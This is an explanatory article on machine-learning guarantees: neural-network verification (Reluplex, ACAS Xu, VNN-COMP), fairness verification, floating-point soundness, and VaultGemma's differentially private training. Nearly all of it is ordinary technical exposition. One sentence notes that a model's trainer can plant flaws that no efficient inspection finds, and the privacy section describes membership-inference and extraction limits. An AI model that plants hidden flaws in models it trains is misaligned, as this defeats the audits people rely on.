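# Building privacy, robustness and fairness guarantees into machine-learning models instead of verifying them after training

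## Two ways to obtain a guarantee about a learned model

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might take the pixel values of a photograph, compute a score for every possible label and return the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs with the correct answers on a collection of examples and changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error. A neural network, which chains many simple layers of arithmetic, can have millions or billions of parameters, and no person chooses any of them.

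Developers usually judge a trained model by its accuracy, the share of correct answers on test examples kept out of training. Because accuracy is an average over the examples collected, developers can't tell from it whether a slight change to one input would flip the answer, whether a loan model would have decided differently had the applicant been of another sex, or whether an outsider could work out from the model that its training data included a particular patient. They can answer such a question by proving the right property, a precise mathematical statement about a model or its training. In verification after training, a developer trains the model first, then tries to prove or refute the property with the parameters fixed. A developer can instead arrange the model's training, structure or selection so that the property must hold. The property then holds by construction, and the finished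 model needs no separate proof.

### From programs to models

Both approaches come from software engineering. In formal verification, M ⊨ P means that system M satisfies property P, which an engineer proves with mathematical logic for all inputs or all executions at once. For example, M might be a program with several parts running at the same time, and P the property that they never get stuck waiting for each other. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing extended this notation to machine learning in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), writing D, M ⊨ P. Here M is the trained model, P is a property such as robustness, privacy or fairness, and D is the data, with the assumptions about it made explicit.

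D is needed because models are built to handle unseen data, and a proof about such data requires a description of it, such as "every image within a given distance of this one" or "every population of applicants similar to the one in the training set". Wing points to a circularity, since the assumptions in that description may well be the ones used to build the model. When real inputs fall outside D, the theorem is still true but does not apply to them.

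Most of Wing's article concerns proofs about finished models, but near the end Wing asks whether developers could add the property P "as a constraint as we train and test M", so that it holds when the model goes into use. Research on "verified AI", which aims for provable assurances that systems meet mathematically stated requirements, treats this problem as the challenge of trustworthy-by-construction design. The task is to design a learning component that provably satisfies a formal specification. This includes choosing the dataset, model structure, input features and training settings, and finding a way to repair the model or the specification when the attempt fails, for example by feeding each violation that a checker finds back to the learner.

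The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. Edsger Dijkstra's *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968) proposed deriving programs from their specifications instead of proving given programs correct afterwards. In the paper's example, one process puts portions of data into a buffer and another takes them out, but must never take from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduces a counter n for the number of portions, restates the requirement as n ≥ 0, and looks for actions that could violate it. The only one is removing a portion when n = 0, so the program postpones removal until n ≥ 1. This reasoning produces the program and its proof together. Dijkstra adds that it saves work, because someone given only the finished program would have to read all of it to check that nothing else changes n, which the person building it already knows.

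Software engineers now call this correctness by construction. *X-by-Construction Meets AI* (ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues, 2025) describes it as refining a specification step by step into code, with testing used only to validate the process. Anthony Hall and colleagues at Praxis Critical Systems turned it into an industrial method, and the overview *Correctness by Construction* reports fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code.

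Stepwise refinement does not apply directly to a neural network, because an optimiser sets the parameters instead of an engineer deriving them one by one. The engineer does, however, control the model's design and training procedure.

### Where a guarantee can enter

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, raises the question of whether safety should be a constraint, a term in the loss or a choice of architecture. These options differ a good deal in what they can guarantee. A loss term that penalises violations makes them rarer but does not ensure that they are gone, as Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *CAffNet*. Even a solver that enforces a rule exactly at every training step may not be enough. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out that such solvers are typically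 absent once the model is in use, so the network must rely on what it has learned of the rule, perhaps imperfectly.

There are four places where a real guarantee can enter.

A guarantee can be proved about the **training algorithm**, so that it holds for whatever model the algorithm produces. Differential privacy, the main example, bounds how much any one person's record can change the distribution of the algorithm's output. Training with interval bounds is a weaker form of this approach. It pushes a network towards being easy to certify, but someone still has to compute a certificate (a checkable bound or proof) for each input.

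Some model architectures have a property at every admissible parameter setting. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves this for one type of network layer, whose response to a change keeps a known direction as long as two conditions on its components hold. Neither condition depends on the layer's learned parameters, so the guarantee covers every step of training under any optimiser, loss or dataset. A post-training verifier would have to repeat its check for each new parameter setting.

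**A test before release.** A procedure can train a candidate model, test it on data kept aside, and release it only if it passes. This is close to verification after training, but the guarantee applies to the whole procedure: the probability that it releases a model that violates the property is at most a small α. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that many prediction tasks have numerous models of nearly equal accuracy, which leaves room to select for properties other than accuracy.

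One way to obtain a guarantee is to leave the network unchanged and have another component correct its output at prediction time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) does this for networks that compress known tables of aviation advisories. It runs the network on every possible input, stores the right answer wherever the network errs, and uses the stored answer in place of the network's output. The combined system is then correct on every input, but only because the inputs form a finite grid and the right answers were known beforehand. Where outputs are continuous, the extra step can move a forbidden output to a permitted one. *Pinet* (2025) distinguishes this from constraining the architecture, since the network being corrected can be of any kind, and reports better results when the correction is already active during training.

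### What a guarantee covers

A method for proving properties is sound if it never declares a false property true. Only a sound method gives a guarantee. A method is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true instance. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Faster verifiers give up completeness, so when one returns "not verified", the model may be fragile, or the verifier's bound may be too loose to prove that it is robust.

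Li and colleagues also separate deterministic from probabilistic methods. A deterministic method never certifies an input whose classification a small perturbation can change. A probabilistic method may do so, typically because it relies on random samples, but with probability at most α, commonly a value such as 0.001. This uncertainty is about whether the certificate is correct, and is separate from any probability in the property being certified. Differential privacy, for example, is defined in terms of probability distributions, but the proof that an algorithm satisfies it can be a deterministic theorem with no α.

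Guarantees also differ in whether they hold for one input or for all. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that no classifier on real-valued inputs is robust at every point, however small the perturbation radius, unless it gives the same answer everywhere. On a straight line from an input of one class to an input of another, the label must change somewhere, and next to that point an arbitrarily small step flips it. Robustness certificates therefore apply to individual inputs, whereas a rule such as "the output never exceeds this limit" can hold on the entire input space.

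### Three costs

Models with guarantees are often less accurate than models without them. Discussions of this gap tend to treat three causes as one, although each needs a different remedy.

One is expressiveness: the constraint may exclude the function that the task needs. How much it excludes can be surprising. A 1-Lipschitz network is one whose output never changes by more than the distance between the inputs. For predicting numbers this is a real loss, since even f(x) = 2x is out of reach. For classification, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, show that it excludes nothing. An ordinary network has some finite Lipschitz constant L; divide all its scores by L and the result is 1-Lipschitz, with the same highest score, hence the same label, on every input. They trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes,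 after assigning the labels at random, so that it could only memorise them. (Division by L makes the network no more robust, of course. It shrinks the margins between the scores along with everything else.)

A second problem is that a model can have the property while the certificate method cannot prove it. Many verifiers use convex relaxation, which replaces the set of values that a layer can produce with a larger convex set, one without dents or gaps, that is easier to compute with. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) give a small example in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. Two inputs range from −1 to 1. The first layers of the network turn them into a pair (u₁, u₂), and the remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The possible pairs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that reach (2, 0)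 and (0, 2). On this set the output is never below 1. But a convex set containing both spike tips must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the formula gives 0. However precisely such a verifier treats each single layer, it cannot report a lower bound above 0, so it cannot prove that the output is at least 1.

Mao and colleagues prove that verifiers that treat any fixed number of layers together face the same barrier. They also show that one can avoid it by adding a moderate number of units to the network without changing its function. A relaxation that considers several units jointly can then compute exact bounds. So whether a proof succeeds depends partly on how the network represents its function.

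This drawback can turn into the first one. Suppose a developer accepts only networks that a given verifier can bound exactly. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, find that if the verifier uses a relaxation that treats each unit separately, no acceptable network of the common ReLU type can express certain quite simple functions of several variables. This restriction applies only when the bounds must be exact. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, prove that if a small error is tolerable, every continuous function on a bounded region has an approximating network whose simplest bounds, a lower and upper limit for each number, are as tight as one likes. However, their construction grows exponentially, and no efficient one exists under a standard assumption of complexity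 theory.

The third drawback is that training can fail to find good models that exist, sometimes because of the loss function and sometimes because of a shortage of data. Béthune and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz classifiers partly to a default setting in the usual loss function. With that setting adjusted, a small network reached 88.2% accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. On the shortage of data, Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet learning the robust one takes exponentially many examples. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic for image tasks, which suggests that the problem lies in training. Extending that conclusion from the datasets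 to images in general requires assuming that the datasets are representative.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best certifiably robust models still have a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than models that have only been shown to withstand known attacks. This comparison alone does not show what causes the difference, because some of those other models may be as robust as they appear even though no available method can prove it.

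### The constant classifier

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always answers "1". It is strongly robust, because no perturbation changes its answer, but useless. It also satisfies individual fairness, the condition that changing only someone's sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, never changes the output. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) works with the broader demand that similar people receive similar treatment. It observes that treating everybody identically always meets this demand, so choosing among fair classifiers requires a separate measure of usefulness. The constant classifier is also perfectly private if the developer fixed its answer without looking at any data.

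A robustness figure means little without the model's accuracy. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) distinguishes three quantities: accuracy, the probability that a perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged, and accuracy on perturbed inputs. When accuracy is below one half, raising the probability of an unchanged prediction lowers accuracy on perturbed inputs, because most of the predictions being made stable are wrong.

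Certified accuracy combines the two requirements by measuring the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate proves the label stable within radius r. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always predicts the same class has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius. A robust model has to beat that figure at a radius that matters for its use. The accuracy given up for the guarantee is the gap between the robust model's certified accuracy at that radius and the ordinary accuracy of a model trained without the guarantee.

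## Verifying finished networks, from aircraft collision avoidance to fairness

The best-known test case for verification after training is a set of 45 small neural networks that compute collision-avoidance advice for drones. They are an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the unmanned version of a new airborne collision avoidance system. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a table of over two gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft hardware would lack the memory for it. The networks that replace the table take up less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out errors in a network, because sensor readings can take any value in a continuous range and only some of those values can be simulated.

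Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It computes a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 units in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

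Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove ten properties of these networks. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Each property is expressed as a range for each input and a linear condition on the outputs. An input within those ranges violates the property if the resulting outputs don't meet the condition.

### Splitting on ReLUs

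Every hidden unit in these networks is a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the sign of every sum were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, could search for a violation quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs, too many to check one by one.

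The Reluplex solver avoids splitting the problem into cases for most ReLUs. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. Starting from an arbitrary assignment of values, it repairs one fault at a time, either a value outside its permitted range or a ReLU whose output is not max(0, x). It splits the problem in two only after repairing the same ReLU five times. The ReLU's input is at least 0 in one branch and at most 0 in the other, and the solver searches both. It also narrows the range of values that other ReLUs can take, which often shows that a ReLU is always on or always off. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds. If some branch yields values that satisfy all the conditions, those values describe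 an input on which the network violates the property.

Reluplex took nearly eight hours to prove the property about aircraft directly ahead for the 42 networks to which it applied. It took about 110 hours to prove, for 41 networks, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and it timed out on the remaining four. Proving another property took 50 hours on a single network. Proof time also depends heavily on the size of the input region. At one test input, proving that no perturbation within a radius of 0.01 changes the advice took 6 seconds, while a radius of 0.1 took four hours.

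Some properties were false. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", one network should have advised either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither. This confirmed a discrepancy with the original table that had already appeared in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is far away and slow, failed on 35 networks. Their behaviour was judged acceptable because they have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification.

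### Why the problem is hard

The slow cases are partly due to the difficulty of the problem itself. Katz and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given ranges produces an output within given ranges. Checking a proposed input is easy because it only requires running the network. To show that finding one can be hard, they turn 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic puzzle, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle lists n clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that all the clauses hold.

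The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. It computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with three entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if all three are false. One ReLU per clause is enough. The output unit adds up the clauses, so it reaches n exactly when all n of them hold, and asking whether the network can output n is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. (A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is possible only if P = NP. This is a statement about the worst case, however. A network trained for a practical task need not resemble a hard puzzle, and a good verifier may be fast on it.

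### Branch and bound

Today's leading verifiers first try to settle a query with bounds that are quick to compute, and split it only where those bounds are too loose. This scheme is called branch and bound. A toy network that Katz and colleagues use as an example shows how it works. The network has one input x and two ReLUs, and its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Suppose the property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Taken separately, each ReLU produces a value between 0 and 1, so this method bounds their sum only by 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the input range at 0. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU always gives 0, so the output is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first ReLU always gives 0, so the output is again at most 1. The property holds on both halves and therefore on the whole range.

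*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes the general procedure, which keeps a list of unresolved input regions. It picks one and computes bounds on the network's output there. If the bounds prove the property, the procedure removes the region from the list. If they show that every input in the region violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise, the procedure splits the region and puts the parts back on the list. Even with simple interval bounds and repeated halving of the inputs, this gives a complete verifier, though it may be very slow.

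Much of the later progress came from tighter bounds and better choices of what to split. The best tools bound each unit with linear functions of the input instead of plain intervals, and adjust these functions to make the result as tight as possible. They process many regions at once on graphics processors. When the input is an image with thousands of pixels, they split on ReLUs, as Reluplex does, because splitting the range of each pixel would produce far too many regions.

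### What current verifiers can handle

An annual contest, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on common hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the latest round, in which 13 tools competed on up to 3,618 queries. Alpha-beta-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier from several universities, won. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

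ACAS Xu no longer poses much of a challenge. Three tools settled all 186 queries about the 45 networks, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time, within a limit of 116 seconds each. The winner's results on some of the other benchmarks were more mixed:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advisories in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
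| Database and video-streaming components | 33,000 to 37 million | Bounded error; larger input gives larger output | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of grid limits stay within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
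| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 queries about VGG16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters, though these ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values. It failed on over a third of the queries about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The designers of these transformers had made them easier to verify by cutting them down to two or three layers, but networks that small classify only about 60% of the ten-class CIFAR-10 images correctly.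 However, the benchmark's designers, who also develop alpha-beta-CROWN, had removed the images that a simple verifier could handle, so 123 out of 200 understates how often a proof succeeds on images without a known counterexample.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. This result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers had also removed images with known counterexamples, and without those a false claim of robustness would probably go unnoticed. ACT received penalties for ten answers elsewhere in the contest. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even when a verification method is sound in theory, the program that implements it may have bugs.

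The best verification tool can fail to reach an answer even on networks trained specifically to be verifiable. On six such image classifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

The contest includes a language task motivated by chatbots that must disclose that they are machines. A language model converts a user's question into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses the list to detect whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. Only the classifier is verified. The property covers a box around the numbers for some rewordings that the researchers generated, so other rewordings may lie outside it.

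### Twenty-five classifiers and no proof of fairness

A robustness query covers only the inputs near one given input. Individual fairness is harder to verify because it covers every possible pair of people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. The verifier must analyse two copies of the network at once, over the entire input space.

In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) attempted this for 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, which predict a person's income, credit risk or response to a bank's marketing. They took most of the networks from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work, and the others from earlier research. A general-purpose constraint solver settled only one of the 25 in 30 hours. Their tool, Fairify, therefore divides the input space into hundreds or thousands of regions. Within a small region many ReLUs always output 0, so the tool deletes them and gives the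 solver a smaller network.

With half an hour per network, Fairify found violations in 19 networks, left 6 undecided and proved none fair. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) cites this result to argue that fairness should be part of training. But the result could reflect unfair models or a weak verifier.

The 19 networks could not be proved fair because they are unfair. Each violation is a pair of inputs that anyone can run through the network. Some answers concern a version from which Fairify had also deleted neurons that only seemed inactive, but going by the published counts, each of the 19 has at least one violation that does not depend on this shortcut. Given twice the time and smaller regions, Fairify also found violations in three of the six undecided networks. So even a perfect verifier could have proved at most three of the 25 fair, or four if the shortcut was misleading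 in one case. The three that stayed undecided show the verifier's weakness. One has only 40 neurons, yet Fairify could not settle any of the nine regions it tried.

A verdict of "unfair" means less than it may seem to, though, because one pair of people anywhere in the input space is enough to produce it, however unlikely they are to exist. Biswas and Rajan's example is two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. Ordinary training does not make a network ignore race or sex completely, and if either has any influence on the score, it will probably change the decision for somebody close to the threshold. Nearly all such networks are therefore likely to fail. The verdict also hides large differences between them. Fairify settled all 201 regions for two of the credit-risk networks, and found violations in 195 regions for one and in 2 for the other. *FairQuant* (2024), a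 later and faster verifier, is more informative because it reports what percentage of inputs it can certify as fair or show to be unfair.

Withholding the sensitive attribute from the model is a much easier way to satisfy the definition. For that reason, Boetius and colleagues consider individual fairness in this sense insufficient and verify a form of group fairness instead, such as whether a disadvantaged group's approval rate is at least 80% of the advantaged group's. Branch and bound works here too. The verifier adds up the probability of all regions where approval is certain to get a lower limit on the approval rate, and does the same with rejections to get an upper limit. Splitting the regions further brings the two limits closer together. Their tool took less than a minute to solve problems that an earlier one could not solve in 15 minutes. The result holds only for the assumed distribution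 of applicants, so a bank with different customers would need a new proof.

### What a failed proof leaves undone

Verification after training does not depend on how the model was made. Biswas and Rajan could check networks that other people had posted online. An auditor can do the same with the parameters, or with a cryptographic proof from an owner who keeps them secret, if the tool supports the network's operations. Verification does not change the model, so its accuracy stays the same. When a property does not hold, the developer usually gets a counterexample, which can reveal a fault in the network or, as with ACAS Xu, in the specification.

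But verifying a model does not make it any fairer, as Zhang and Sun point out. If verification fails, the developer has to change the model, by retraining or with an automated repair method, and then verify the new version, which may also fail. If the verifier cannot decide whether the property holds, the developer does not even get a counterexample to learn from. Some properties cannot be verified on a finished model at all. Differential privacy, for example, is a property of the training algorithm, so nobody can establish it from one set of parameters. Theoretical work also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant certain flaws that no efficient inspection will find.

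### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks assume exact real-number arithmetic, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds as it calculates. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, but (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between machines and software libraries.

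*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing verifiers are sound for an ideal network with unlimited precision, not for the one that users run. According to *TAO* (2025), real-number proofs can certify networks that fail in floating-point execution, and results can even vary with how a system schedules its parallel operations. The errors are tiny, but verification has to cover the worst case, and a proof may hold by only a very small margin.

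Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Earlier rounds of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to respect the limits exactly and recomputed every output with one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdicts reproducible, although another version might give a different verdict in borderline cases.

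Some tools do account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the contest, does so when run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. A more thorough approach is to verify the code that implements the network, including all its floating-point operations. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

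Rounding error can also undermine guarantees that are built into a model. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines this problem for certificates that rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change. The theorem behind these certificates is about real numbers, so it protects the running program only if the margin it leaves is larger than the rounding error.

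## A language model trained with differential privacy

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, by training on huge collections of web pages, code and articles. Some of that text contains personal details, and ordinary models can repeat parts of it word for word. VaultGemma's training algorithm puts a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training text can affect the model, and Google published that limit with the model.

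The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

### What ε = 2 permits

Let A be a randomised training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

For VaultGemma, the output is the trained model and a record is one sequence. If ε and δ were both 0, the probability of producing any given model would be the same with or without the record. With ε = 2, including the record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e² ≈ 7.39, apart from the tiny δ.

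Suppose an attacker has a test for whether a certain text was in the training data, and 1% of models trained without the text falsely test positive. Let O be the set of models that test positive. The definition then implies that at most 7.4% of models trained with the text test positive. More computing power or background knowledge can't raise this limit, because the definition applies to any set O.

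The limit is weaker for an attacker who can tolerate more false alarms. Applying the definition to the "no" answers as well shows that a test could be wrong as little as 12% of the time in both directions, and so right 88% of the time. An ε of 2 therefore rules out near-certain conclusions about an individual record but still allows well-informed guesses.

The definition also limits the recovery of secrets. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that an attacker's chance of extracting a secret is at most δ + e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model. For a random six-digit code in a single sequence, the chance can rise from one in a million to at most 7.4 in a million. If the secret is one of only ten equally likely values, the chance could rise from 10% to 74%.

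### Clipping and noise

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each training example, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and takes a small step. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, so there is no limit on its influence. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, sets one. Each step has four parts:

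1. **Sampling.** Every training sequence enters the batch independently with the same small probability. This is known as Poisson sampling, and it makes the batch size vary. VaultGemma's batches contained 517,989 sequences on average.
2. **Clipping.** The algorithm computes a separate gradient g for each sequence and multiplies it by min(1, C/‖g‖). Gradients longer than C shrink to length C, and the others stay as they are.
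3. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. For VaultGemma, σ was about 0.614.
4. **Update.** It changes the parameters using the noisy sum. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 such steps.

The proof starts with a single training step, which *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes as a game. An attacker knows both possible datasets, the sampling probability and the noise level, and tries to tell from the update which dataset the algorithm used. Clipping ensures that the sequence that differs between the datasets shifts the sum by at most C, so the attacker has to distinguish two bell curves of width σC whose centres are at most C apart. The number of parameters makes no difference because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

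With VaultGemma's σ, the centres can be 1.6 standard deviations apart, which would be poor protection if the attacker knew that the sequence was in the batch. Sampling makes up for this because each sequence enters few batches and the attacker does not know which ones. The 13 trillion training tokens amount to about 13 billion sequences, so each had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch. Over the entire run, each sequence entered about four batches on average.

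The remaining task is to add up the privacy loss over all steps. For one step, this loss is the logarithm of the probability ratio of the observed update with and without the sequence in the data. The loss is random because it depends on the random noise. Adding up the worst cases would give a uselessly large total, so a program called a privacy accountant computes how the total is distributed. Roughly, ε is a level that the total exceeds only with probability δ. Better accountants give stronger guarantees for the same algorithm. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) examines one setting in which an older method gives ε < 3.43 and a newer one gives ε < 1.96.

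The bound on total privacy loss holds even if the attacker sees every noisy update, so it also covers the final parameters and anything users later compute from them. The proof does not depend on the network's architecture, so the guarantee does not limit which functions the network can represent. However, the noise added during training hides some of the information in the data, so the model learns less from it.

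### Small models and enormous batches

The algorithm adds the same amount of noise to the sum of the gradients however many examples are in the batch. Doubling the batch therefore halves the noise in the average gradient but doubles the computation for each step. To find the best use of a fixed computing budget, McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and fitted curves to the results (*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, 2025).

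Researchers found that private models should be much smaller than ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations for training, the best size is about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The usual advice is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, but with ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is between 1,000 and 100,000. Adding computing power also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, going beyond about 10²⁰ operations brings little improvement unless the developer collects more data or accepts weaker privacy.

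VaultGemma's design follows a refined version of these laws. Its training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or some 50,000 per parameter, on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. Google chose short sequences so that it could use larger batches. The final loss was within 1% of the predicted value.

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

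| Benchmark | Random guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
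| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on every test and lower than GPT-2 on three of the six tests reported for both. Gemma 3 is a later model with a different training recipe, so privacy is not the only reason for the gap between it and VaultGemma. Private training may also reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others, which an average score may not show.

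### Rare facts

The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of facts, as one would expect from the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. The guarantee applies equally to somebody's phone number and an obscure scientific result.

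Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied what such a model writes when it has not learned the facts. They gave several models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training data as VaultGemma but twice as many parameters, reached 50.3%. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although the real articles were all written after its release. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 27.7% of GPT-2's.

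Ramesh and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which the noise spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones, as it did in models that they fine-tuned (trained further on new text) with differential privacy. They also trained a small model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. At ε = 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. These thresholds do not carry over to VaultGemma, because the small model's whole training set held only a few hundred examples, and VaultGemma's batches of half a million sequences dilute the noise far more.

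### Repeated text

Google tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. The team took about one million samples from the data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when the team accepted continuations that differed by up to 10%. All earlier Gemma models had reproduced some of their training text in this test.

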